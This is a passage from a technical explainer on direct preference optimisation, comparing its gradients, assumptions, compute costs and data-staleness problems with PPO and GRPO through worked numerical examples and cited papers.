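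Because standard DPO trains without generating, it never measures the KL penalty. The penalty is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so evaluating it requires samples from that policy, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. The penalty shaped the formula for π\*, but Raheja and Pochhi observe that it applies only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the policy before it gets there. To restore that restraint, Song and colleagues proposed a hybrid method that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from new responses. The model has to generate these responses during training, but they need no labels or rewards.

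### The gradient

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

with $\hat r$ the implicit reward. Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(…) is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin get a small push, and pairs in the wrong order get a large one.

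Suppose that β = 0.1 and that these are the log-probabilities of the two responses:

| | Trained policy | Reference policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −53 | −50 | −3 |

The trained policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to give the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474. The gradient weight is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.378, or 0.038 after multiplying by β.

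The next table shows how the loss and the weight (before the factor β) change with the log-ratios.

| Situation | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| The example above | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| After further training | +4 | −8 | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.231 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

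At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 and a weight of one half.

When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight and simply raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, the model could degenerate into meaningless text. But the weight never reaches zero, so if a pair has only one label, a larger margin always gives a lower loss. If many labellers judge the same pair and 73% prefer A, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. Real datasets usually contain one label per pair, so finding the right margin depends on the network generalising across similar pairs, on a small learning rate, and on stopping in time.

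The loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same gap as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start of training.

### The training loop

Standard DPO repeats a short cycle:

1. The software loads a batch of prompts, each with its chosen and rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues used 64 pairs per batch.
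2. The trained policy computes the log-probability of both responses, and the software looks up or computes the same two numbers for the reference policy. Each pair therefore needs four log-probabilities.
3. The software works out the margin, the loss and the gradient, and updates the trained policy.
4. It moves on to the next batch, and after the last one it can start again from the beginning.

In the example, the update changes the trained policy's −40 and −53 but not the reference policy's −42 and −50. The software can therefore compute the reference numbers once, before training, and store them. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, describes doing this for DPO on a model with 70 billion parameters. This saved the memory that a second copy of the model would have taken, and in tests of this and another memory-saving change, the training losses were nearly identical.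 *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that stored numbers restrict the run to one reference policy. PPO can't compute its reference probabilities before training because the responses don't exist yet.

### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and reinforcement learning on the same objective have the same best policy. This holds under several assumptions.

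DPO assumes that people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. Circular preferences and mixed tastes, discussed earlier, can break this assumption, but so can preferences with a consistent ordering. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 73%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how this kind of failure limits DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the assumption unreasonable for data pooled from many labellers, though they adopt it for most of their analysis. A reward model trained on the same pairs usually makes the same assumption, so this problem is rarely a reason to prefer PPO, but it is a reason to prefer a verifier where one exists.

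The policy also has to be flexible enough to represent π\*. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses cases where it isn't, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model is accurate but no available policy equals π\*, reinforcement learning still finds the available policy with the highest objective. DPO finds the one whose log-ratios best predict the labels, which can be a worse policy. DPO has the advantage when the policy is flexible enough but the reward model is too simple to express the true reward. The paper's example is an earlier system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. When the policy and the reward model are both too limited, either method can produce the better policy.

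With limited data, the methods can differ even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues built a task where the reward depends on only k of d possible features. With n labelled pairs, DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d/n, while a reward model fitted to exploit the sparsity has an error of roughly (k log d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and 69/n, ignoring constants. The task was designed to separate the methods, so we can't infer from it how large the gap is for real language models.

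Finally, the data must cover the responses that matter. The strict equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible response. Song and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because fitting a dataset can be expected to make the reward accurate only on average, over responses like those in the dataset. For instance, a policy that gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 has the same loss on that pair as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.1 and leaves 0.6 for unlabelled responses.

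Song and colleagues' result is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' proof that DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same policy however poor the coverage is, because the two papers make different comparisons. Swamy and colleagues compare DPO with reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to the same pairs. They assume that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, so both methods inherit the same errors. Song and colleagues ask how close each method gets to the best policy for the true reward, and they assume that a separate reward model's scores stay within a fixed range. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because a log-ratio can grow indefinitely.

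*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that the equivalence also fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that π\* is still more likely to give it than the chosen one. Suppose the reference policy is 10 times as likely to give the rejected response as the chosen one, the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. Then π\* is still 3.7 times as likely to give the rejected response. This is a problem for anyone who expects DPO to make the chosen response the more likely one. It is harder to see as a failure of the equivalence, because by the paper's own formula π\* is also the optimum for reinforcement learning. The problem comes from the KL penalty, which both methods share, and a smaller β reduces it. With β = 0.1, the reference policy would have to favour the rejected response by a factor of more than 22,000 for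 π\* to favour it too.

### Where the pairs come from

The DPO formula holds for any two responses to which the reference policy gives nonzero probability. The derivation therefore doesn't require the reference policy to generate the pairs, although Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO that way.

The three experiments in "Direct Preference Optimization" differed in how closely the preference data matched the model at the start of DPO training. For film reviews, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on existing reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the four, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total, all from the model that DPO then trained. For summaries of Reddit posts, the team reused human preferences that other researchers had collected on outputs from a different, similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue, it used 170,000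 conversations published by the AI company Anthropic, with responses from an unidentified large model.

For its dialogue experiment, "Direct Preference Optimization" fine-tunes Pythia-2.8B, a general-purpose model, on only the chosen responses to reduce the initial mismatch with the unknown model that produced the dataset. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO. It only approximates the unknown model, which also produced the rejected responses that the fine-tuning leaves out.

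The standard procedure uses a fixed dataset, but the DPO loss doesn't require one. The same formula applies to pairs from human writers, another company's model, the reference policy or the current policy. Shi and colleagues define online DPO as the same loss on pairs from a sampler that may depend on the current policy. The gradient leaves out that dependence and treats each new pair like one from a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO-trained model could label responses to new prompts and learn from them. Regenerating the pairs keeps them closer to what the model now produces, but it brings generation and labelling back into the training loop.

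## What each loop costs in compute

GRPO and DPO do about the same amount of arithmetic per response, but GRPO takes much longer. Most of the extra time goes into generation, because GPUs are far less efficient at producing new text than at processing existing text. PPO also generates responses during training, and it trains a second network as well. DPO generates nothing during training, but somebody has to write and label its preference pairs first.

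### Models held in memory

PPO uses four networks. It trains the policy and the value network, and keeps the reward model and the reference policy frozen. For each parameter of a trained network, the software stores the parameter, its gradient, and two running averages that Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, needs. A frozen network needs only its parameters, so it takes about a quarter of the memory.

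If every network has N parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference policy | 10N |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference policy | 6N |
| GRPO with a verifier | Policy | Reference policy | 5N |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 4N |
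| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 5N |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | Policy | None | 4N |

These totals are approximate because software often stores some numbers at lower precision than others. Frozen networks are also easier to fit in memory, since developers can compress them, move them off the main GPUs or run them as separate services (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*). SimPO and ORPO, two variants of DPO, remove the reference policy from the loss.

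Responses also take up memory. All three methods store intermediate results for each response while computing its gradient. PPO and GRPO also need a key-value (KV) cache during generation, which holds results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't reprocess the whole text for each new one. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 caches about 260 million numbers for a 1,000-token response. At two bytes each, that is about 0.5 GB, or 34 GB for 64 responses at once. Many newer models use a form of attention with a smaller cache, but the cache still grows with every token. Systems that generate and train on separate GPUs also need at least one extra copy of the policy.

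### Counting operations

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token, whether it is generating the token or scoring an existing one. These are a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass.

The 2N figure leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For the model above, assuming a standard design, this work adds about 2% at 1,000 tokens and about a third at 16,000.

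The next table assumes 1,000-token responses, networks of equal size and one training pass over each response. It ignores the prompt.

| Step | DPO, one pair | GRPO, eight responses | PPO, eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the responses | None | 16,000N | 16,000N |
| Train the policy | 12,000N | 48,000N | 48,000N |
| Score with the reference policy | 4,000N | 16,000N, if used | 16,000N |
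| Score with the reward model | None | 16,000N, if used | 16,000N |
| Run and train the value network | None | None | 64,000N |
| Total | 16,000N | 64,000N to 96,000N | 160,000N |

One GRPO prompt therefore takes at least four times as much compute as one DPO pair, but it also uses four times as many responses. Per response, both take 8,000N FLOPs when GRPO uses a verifier and no KL penalty, because DPO uses 2N per token for the reference policy and GRPO uses the same amount for generation. PPO takes 20,000N per response, 40% of it for the value network, and each further pass over the batch adds 12,000N.

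GRPO's compute per prompt grows in proportion to the group size. With the 64 answers per prompt that Shao and colleagues used, GRPO needs at least 512,000N operations per prompt, which is enough to train on 32 DPO pairs.

Some of this work is wasted on groups whose responses all get the same reward. Training can skip such a group, but generating it has already taken 16,000N operations. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) presents a method that reduces this waste by starting with a few responses per prompt and generating more only where the rewards vary most. On mathematics, the method reached a target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer responses than standard GRPO.

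### Why generation is slow

The model can process an existing 1,000-token response in a single pass, because every token is known and the GPU can work on all the positions at once. Generating a new response of the same length takes 1,000 passes in sequence, because the model needs each token before it can compute the probabilities for the next. Adding GPUs can make each pass faster, but the passes must still run in order.

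Each of these passes also uses the GPU poorly. When generating a single response, the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, on a GPU that can read 3 trillion bytes and perform 500 trillion operations per second. Reading the parameters takes about 5.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.03 milliseconds. The GPU therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory, and a 1,000-token response takes 5.3 seconds. Scoring the same response takes the same number of operations but only about 0.03 seconds, because a single read of the parameters serves all 1,000 tokens.

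Generating many responses together saves a lot of time because they share each read of the parameters. But the GPU also has to read each response's own KV cache at every step. With 64 responses and the 0.5 GB caches from earlier, generation takes about 11 seconds. Training on the same responses takes about 6 seconds, even though it requires three times as many operations.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured the benefit of large batches on LLaMA3.1-8B, with each copy of the model split across two GPUs. Producing the next token took 15.37 milliseconds with one response in progress and 24.41 milliseconds with 128, so the larger batch produced 128 times as many tokens in 1.6 times the time. Part of this gain probably comes from using copies of the model that would be idle with only one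 response.

Even with batching, generation leaves much of the hardware unused. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *OPPO* that GPU utilisation stayed below 40% while the policy generated responses, on three types of GPU. The scoring and training stages used the GPUs more fully.

### Waiting for the longest response

Real responses vary a great deal in length, unlike the equal-length ones considered so far. In a synchronous system, training starts only when the whole batch is complete. If 127 responses have 1,000 tokens and one has 16,000, the average length is only about 1,100 tokens, but the batch still needs 16,000 decoding steps.

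Such batches are common. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. Three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest reached the limit. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 2.18% of responses went past 16,000 tokens. At that rate, a batch of 128 contains an average of 2.8 such responses, and if lengths are independent, 94% of batches contain at least one.

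The longest responses are also the least efficient to generate, because fewer others remain to share each read of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that a single unfinished response accounted for 46% to 82% of generation time, depending on the length limit. With a 16,000-token limit, each GPU averaged 13.71 trillion operations per second while most responses were still running, and 0.11 trillion near the end. He, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *History Rhymes* that when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, the first GPU to finish its responses sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

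A lower length limit would shorten the wait, but it can cut off a lot of reasoning. In a test in *CTRL* (2026), a model in thinking mode had a median response length of 8,519 tokens, and a 16,000-token limit truncated 19.1% of its responses.

Engineers have found several ways to shorten the wait without a lower limit:

- Gao and colleagues start 25% more prompts than they need, and 25% more responses per prompt, then keep the first ones to finish. Prompts that take too long go into a separate round with other slow prompts. With this and other changes to the system, training ran 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with veRL, a widely used training library. Keeping the first responses to finish tilts some groups towards short answers, but accuracy was nearly identical to that of ordinary synchronous training.
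- He and colleagues use a prompt's responses from the previous pass through the dataset as drafts. The current policy checks several draft tokens in one pass and keeps those it accepts, which in theory leaves the distribution of responses unchanged. They estimate that 75% to 95% of the old tokens are reusable. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast.
- Zhao and colleagues split the model across more GPUs once few responses remain, which cut generation time by up to 34.6%.

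Many systems instead keep generating while training is under way, which hides much of the wait but makes the samples staler.

### Measured shares of training time

Published measurements of the share of training time spent on generation vary widely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, cites figures of about 70%, 85% and over 90% from other work, the first from Gao and colleagues. The survey's own runs gave 49% and 58%.

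| Measurement | Setup | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter models, GRPO, limit of 16,000 tokens | 91% for mathematics, 84% for code |
| He and colleagues, longer limits | The same, with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, GRPO, limit of 16,000 tokens, 32 H800 GPUs | 72% for mathematics, 66% for code, 71% with a language model as judge |
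| Zhao and colleagues | LLaMA3.1-8B, batches of 128, several length limits, eight A40 GPUs | 64% to 82% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, GRPO, 16 Ascend 910B processors, first 60 steps | 49%, or 58% with longer responses |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO, four A40 GPUs | At least 50% |

Much of the spread comes from response length. Gholipour and colleagues replayed the prompt and response lengths of real traffic on a commercial AI service, where answers are fairly short, and generation's share was 49%. When they kept the prompts and lengthened the responses to imitate extended reasoning, it rose to 58%. They present these runs as a small illustration, not as a benchmark of the software.

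The limit on response length is a poor guide on its own to how much of the training time generation takes. Gao and colleagues and He and colleagues both used GRPO, veRL and a limit of 16,000 tokens, but generation for mathematics took 72% of the time in Gao and colleagues' work and 91% in He and colleagues'. Most of the responses in Gao and colleagues' runs were short. In He and colleagues' run, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so the result would have depended on when they measured it. The teams also used models of different sizes, so response length may not explain the whole gap.

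How the reward is computed also affects how the time is divided. In Gao and colleagues' breakdown, computing rewards took 5% of the time for mathematics, where the software only checks answers against rules, 7% with a language model as judge, and 13% for code, where the software runs tests. Training took 21% to 23% in all three cases. A slower reward calculation reduces generation's share of the time, even though generation takes just as long.

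Generation is much less efficient than training. It needs a third as many operations, but in Gao and colleagues' mathematics run it took about three times as long, or roughly nine times as long per operation. Training alone on the same responses would have been about four times as fast as the full GRPO loop in that run, and at least 11 times as fast in He and colleagues' run. Removing generation would have made the survey's first run only about twice as fast. These ratios are rough estimates of DPO's advantage, because its loop still has to score responses with the reference policy unless those scores are stored.

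The share of time spent on each step is less informative when generation and training run at once on separate GPUs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly released models, describes such a system. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 machines generated responses and 8 trained on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The report estimates that generation used about five times as much compute as training for this model, and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. Based on the report's own figures, the ratio for the larger model appears to be ten, since 20 machines were generating and the 8 training machines, busy a quarter of the time, were equivalent to 2 running constantly.

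*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to train the same models. Generation took 87% of the energy for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's own post-training, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning. The model's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Post-training the ordinary instruction-following version took a seventeenth as much energy, but generation still used 4.7 times as much as the reinforcement learning updates. Reinforcement learning used about 4,340 of that version's 5,659 kilowatt-hours, and supervised fine-tuning and DPO together used the remaining 1,320 or so.

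### What the preference pairs cost

DPO's low training compute doesn't include producing the pairs. Sampling two 1,000-token responses from a model of the same size takes 4,000N operations, and scoring them with a reward model of that size takes another 4,000N. The total of 8,000N is half the 16,000N needed to train on the pair. Sampling and scoring eight responses to pair the best with the worst takes 32,000N, twice the training compute. A larger generating model takes more operations, and human labelling adds wages and delay that the operation count doesn't include.

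PPO often needs labelled pairs as well, to train its reward model. This training takes about 12,000N operations per pair, in addition to the compute for PPO itself. Both PPO and GRPO can skip it by using a verifier, but somebody still has to supply the problems and their answers or tests.

DPO has the advantage that its preference pairs can be made before training. The model generating the responses doesn't change during that job, so the software can start on another prompt whenever a response finishes. A long response causes no waiting until the end of the job, when there are no prompts left to start. In synchronous PPO and GRPO, training has to wait for the longest response in every batch.

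Developers can also reuse the pairs across training runs. If ten runs share a pair selected from eight candidates, its 32,000N operations average 3,200N per run. Ten GRPO runs would each generate their own responses, because the policy's responses depend on the settings being tested.

Reusing preference pairs matters because developers run many experiments before settling on a final recipe. Morrison and colleagues report that development used 97.1% of the compute for DPO on the Olmo 3 models, so the total was about 34 times the compute of the final runs. For reinforcement learning, development used 91% to 93%, and the total was 11 to 14 times the compute of the final runs. DPO development included trying different approaches, so not all of those experiments would have used the same pairs.

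Making training data can take a lot of compute, even when developers do it only once. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs, including pre-training. The synthetic-data total covers supervised fine-tuning data and prompt filtering for reinforcement learning as well as DPO pairs, and the paper doesn't separate them. It does show that a DPO run that needs little compute can depend on a dataset that took a lot of compute to make. Regenerating the pairs during training would mean repeating the generation and labelling at each refresh.

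## How a fixed preference dataset goes stale

A DPO run can end with a low training loss even though the model mostly gives responses that are not in its dataset, because the loss only measures how well the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one in each stored pair.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose a dataset has 64,000 preference pairs and a DPO run goes through it twice in batches of 64, for 2,000 updates in total.

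The dataset can be mismatched to the policy before training starts if another company's model wrote the response pairs. The starting policy might then assign a log-probability of −300 to a typical response in the dataset and −100 to one of its own responses of the same length. The DPO loss doesn't show this mismatch, because it starts at log 2, or about 0.693, for every dataset.

The data starts going stale with the first update. Even if the starting model wrote the pairs, they are 1,000 updates old when the second pass begins. The number of updates is only a rough guide to staleness, since a higher learning rate moves the policy further each time. When the reference policy wrote the data, the KL divergence from that policy is a better guide. In Song and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts, one pass of DPO raised this divergence to 44.9 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters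 and 69.0 for one with 2.8 billion. At a divergence of 44.9, a response from the trained policy is typically about 3 × 10^19 times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy, so a dataset sampled from the reference policy would almost never contain such a response.

The DPO loss falls as the margins on the stored pairs grow, whether the policy's own responses are getting better or worse. The loss on validation pairs from the same source can't distinguish these cases either. An unusually slow fall can suggest that the dataset was mismatched to the policy at the start of training, but only if there is another run to compare it with.

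### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has three possible responses. A is the chosen response, B is the rejected one, and C never appears in the data. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The table compares two policies that training could produce.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0 |
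| Mostly A | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| Mostly C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.41 |

Both trained policies make A nine times as likely as B, so each has a margin of log 9 ≈ 2.2, a loss of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and a gradient weight of 0.1.

A response sampled from the mostly-C policy would be C 90% of the time, and a labeller or reward model could then judge it. The stored pair, however, fits the following two cases equally well. If A's reward is 2.2 and the other two responses have a reward of 0, the mostly-A policy scores 1.53 on the objective with the KL penalty, the reference policy scores 1.04, and the mostly-C policy scores −2.2, so training that ended at the mostly-C policy would have made the model much worse. If C's reward is 5 instead, the mostly-C policy scores 2.29 and beats the mostly-A policy's 1.78.

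A sampled KL penalty can be computed without a judgement of C, by comparing C's probability under the two models. Here log(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9, which is a large penalty when β = 1. The penalty would discourage the move to C even if C were the best response, because it measures the distance between the models, not the quality of the response. In their summarisation runs, Song and colleagues' hybrid of DPO and a sampled KL penalty reduced the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. The models' win rates, judged by GPT-4, also rose by 4 to 6 percentage points.

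Developers can get part of this information without generating new responses by tracking the chosen response's log-probability separately from the margin. Compared with the reference, that log-probability rises by 0.59 in the mostly-A policy and falls by 1.66 in the mostly-C policy. In a real model, though, developers can't tell from a fall which of the many other possible responses gained the probability.

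Training may favor one of the two policies even though their losses are equal. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent would raise A's, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from this reference policy, it would reach a loss of 0.105 with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03, close to the mostly-A policy. C would gain probability only while B was more likely than A. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that a response missing from the dataset gets no preference signal. But a language model's responses share parameters, so training on A and B can also change C's logit.

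### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Their theorem concerns coverage, the degree to which a dataset contains the responses that a given policy would produce. They assume that the reference policy generates the pairs, and they define two conditions:

- **Global coverage** holds if there is a constant M such that no policy at all can make any response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. In symbols, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\le M_{\text{global}}$ for every policy, prompt and response.
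- **Partial coverage** sets the same kind of limit, $M_{\text{partial}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

In the three-response example, a policy that always answers C is 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely to produce C as the reference policy is, so $M_{\text{global}}$ is 20. If the reference policy never produced C, no constant would be large enough.

The theorem compares each method's policy with the best possible one, π\*, using the true objective J. Let δ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. For DPO, this is the implicit reward, and for online reinforcement learning it is the reward model's score. Up to constant factors, the guarantees are

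$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \lesssim M_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\delta}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) \lesssim M_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{\delta}$$

Both bounds reflect the idea that a reward error does more damage when the affected response is more common in the trained policy's outputs than in the dataset. Coverage limits how much more common it can be.

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Song and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. If δ = 0.01 and β = 1, a policy can underrate each of the two covered responses by 0.1 and still meet the accuracy condition. Each then has about 90% of its ideal probability, and the missing 10% or so goes to the response that the reference never produces. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is therefore infinite, so its score on the objective is minus infinity.

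Online reinforcement learning avoids this because it measures the KL penalty on its own responses. Suppose all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its average reward minus the penalty is at least −R. Any policy with a KL divergence above 2R/β has a penalty above 2R, so its total is below −R even if all its responses get the maximum reward. The optimal policy's KL divergence is therefore at most 2R/β, and only policies within this limit need coverage.

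In this proof, the reward model learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO. New responses help by making the KL penalty measurable, but they add no preference information. Raheja and Pochhi restate the theorem but explain it differently, saying that online methods explore good responses missing from the dataset. They also define partial coverage as covering only the best policy, a weaker condition that Song and colleagues conjecture is not enough for online methods that rely on a KL penalty.

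The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real training runs. It proves that a bad policy can meet DPO's accuracy condition, but not that gradient descent will find one. A language model also gives every response a nonzero probability, so it technically always has global coverage, but the constant $M_{\text{global}}$ is enormous. There are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability below 10^−510, which makes $M_{\text{global}}$ greater than 10^510.

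Partial coverage can be weak too. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which still allows a response with a probability of one half to be roughly e^40 times as likely as under the reference policy. The online guarantee also requires a limit on reward scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also apply to reinforcement learning if a reward model could give the unseen response an infinite score, though developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO without a KL penalty. Song and colleagues' hybrid method still performed worse than PPO, so they suggest that coverage may not explain all the benefits of online training.

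Zeng and colleagues give a simpler example, adapted from earlier work. The reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The data ranks the first above the second. A policy that sometimes gives the first response and never the second has a DPO loss of zero, the lowest possible, no matter how often it gives the third. Reinforcement learning instead produces a policy that always gives the first.

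This example depends on two extremes. The reference policy never gives the third response, and the first response is always preferred to the second, which implies an infinite difference in reward. Song and colleagues criticise similar earlier constructions for assuming deterministic preferences and unlimited reward errors, and their own proof needs neither assumption. The example with A, B and C also avoids both extremes, since C has a reference probability of 5% and the margin is finite. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO shouldn't be used when the data covers the responses poorly. Their example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a policy that gives the first response 99.9% of the time also has a loss of zero.

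### Gradients fade on separated pairs

Repeated updates on the same pairs have less and less effect. At a margin of 5, the weight on a pair's gradient is about 0.007, roughly 1/75 of its starting value. A fixed dataset has no new comparisons to replace such pairs, even if the policy has started making mistakes that the old pairs don't contain.

Most of the remaining gradient comes from pairs that the policy still ranks opposite to their labels. At a margin of −5, the weight is 0.993, almost 150 times the weight at +5. Some of these pairs are hard and informative, but others are mislabelled. With more passes over the dataset, the mislabelled pairs therefore contribute a growing share of the gradient.

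A mismatch between the dataset and the initial policy can make the gradient fade too early. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of a chosen response from −200 to −150 while the rejected response's stays the same. The margin is now 5, so the pair has almost no influence left, but the policy still practically never produces the chosen response, which has a probability of about 10^−65.

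*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that if the reference policy gives a chosen response almost no probability, the response's implicit reward is nearly infinite and the gradient vanishes. This can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half, however unlikely its responses are. The gradient fades only after the policy has moved away from the reference.

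### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss can also fall while both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though training reduces the loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

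Some displacement follows from where the chosen responses come from. For responses sampled from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le 0$$

If the chosen responses follow the reference policy's distribution, any change in the policy lowers their average log-probability. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, the usual remedy for initial mismatch, brings the model closer to this situation. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. The average log-probability of the chosen responses can then still rise, but that of the rejected responses must fall by at least as much.

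This doesn't explain the largest falls. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token responses. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
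|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the models learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the tokens that became notably more probable were other spellings of "yes", such as one with a space in front. The harmful changes came from pairs with similar meanings, so that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

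Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. It also has a list for each token, called the unembedding. To compute a token's logit, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If we consider only the hidden embedding, a DPO update moves it in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

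Suppose the unembeddings are (3, 1) for No, (3, 0) for Never and (−3, 4) for Yes. The difference between No and Never is (0, 1), because their shared component cancels out. A small step in that direction raises the logit of Yes four times as much as the logit of No. If the current probabilities of No, Never and Yes are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of No falls even though its logit rises.

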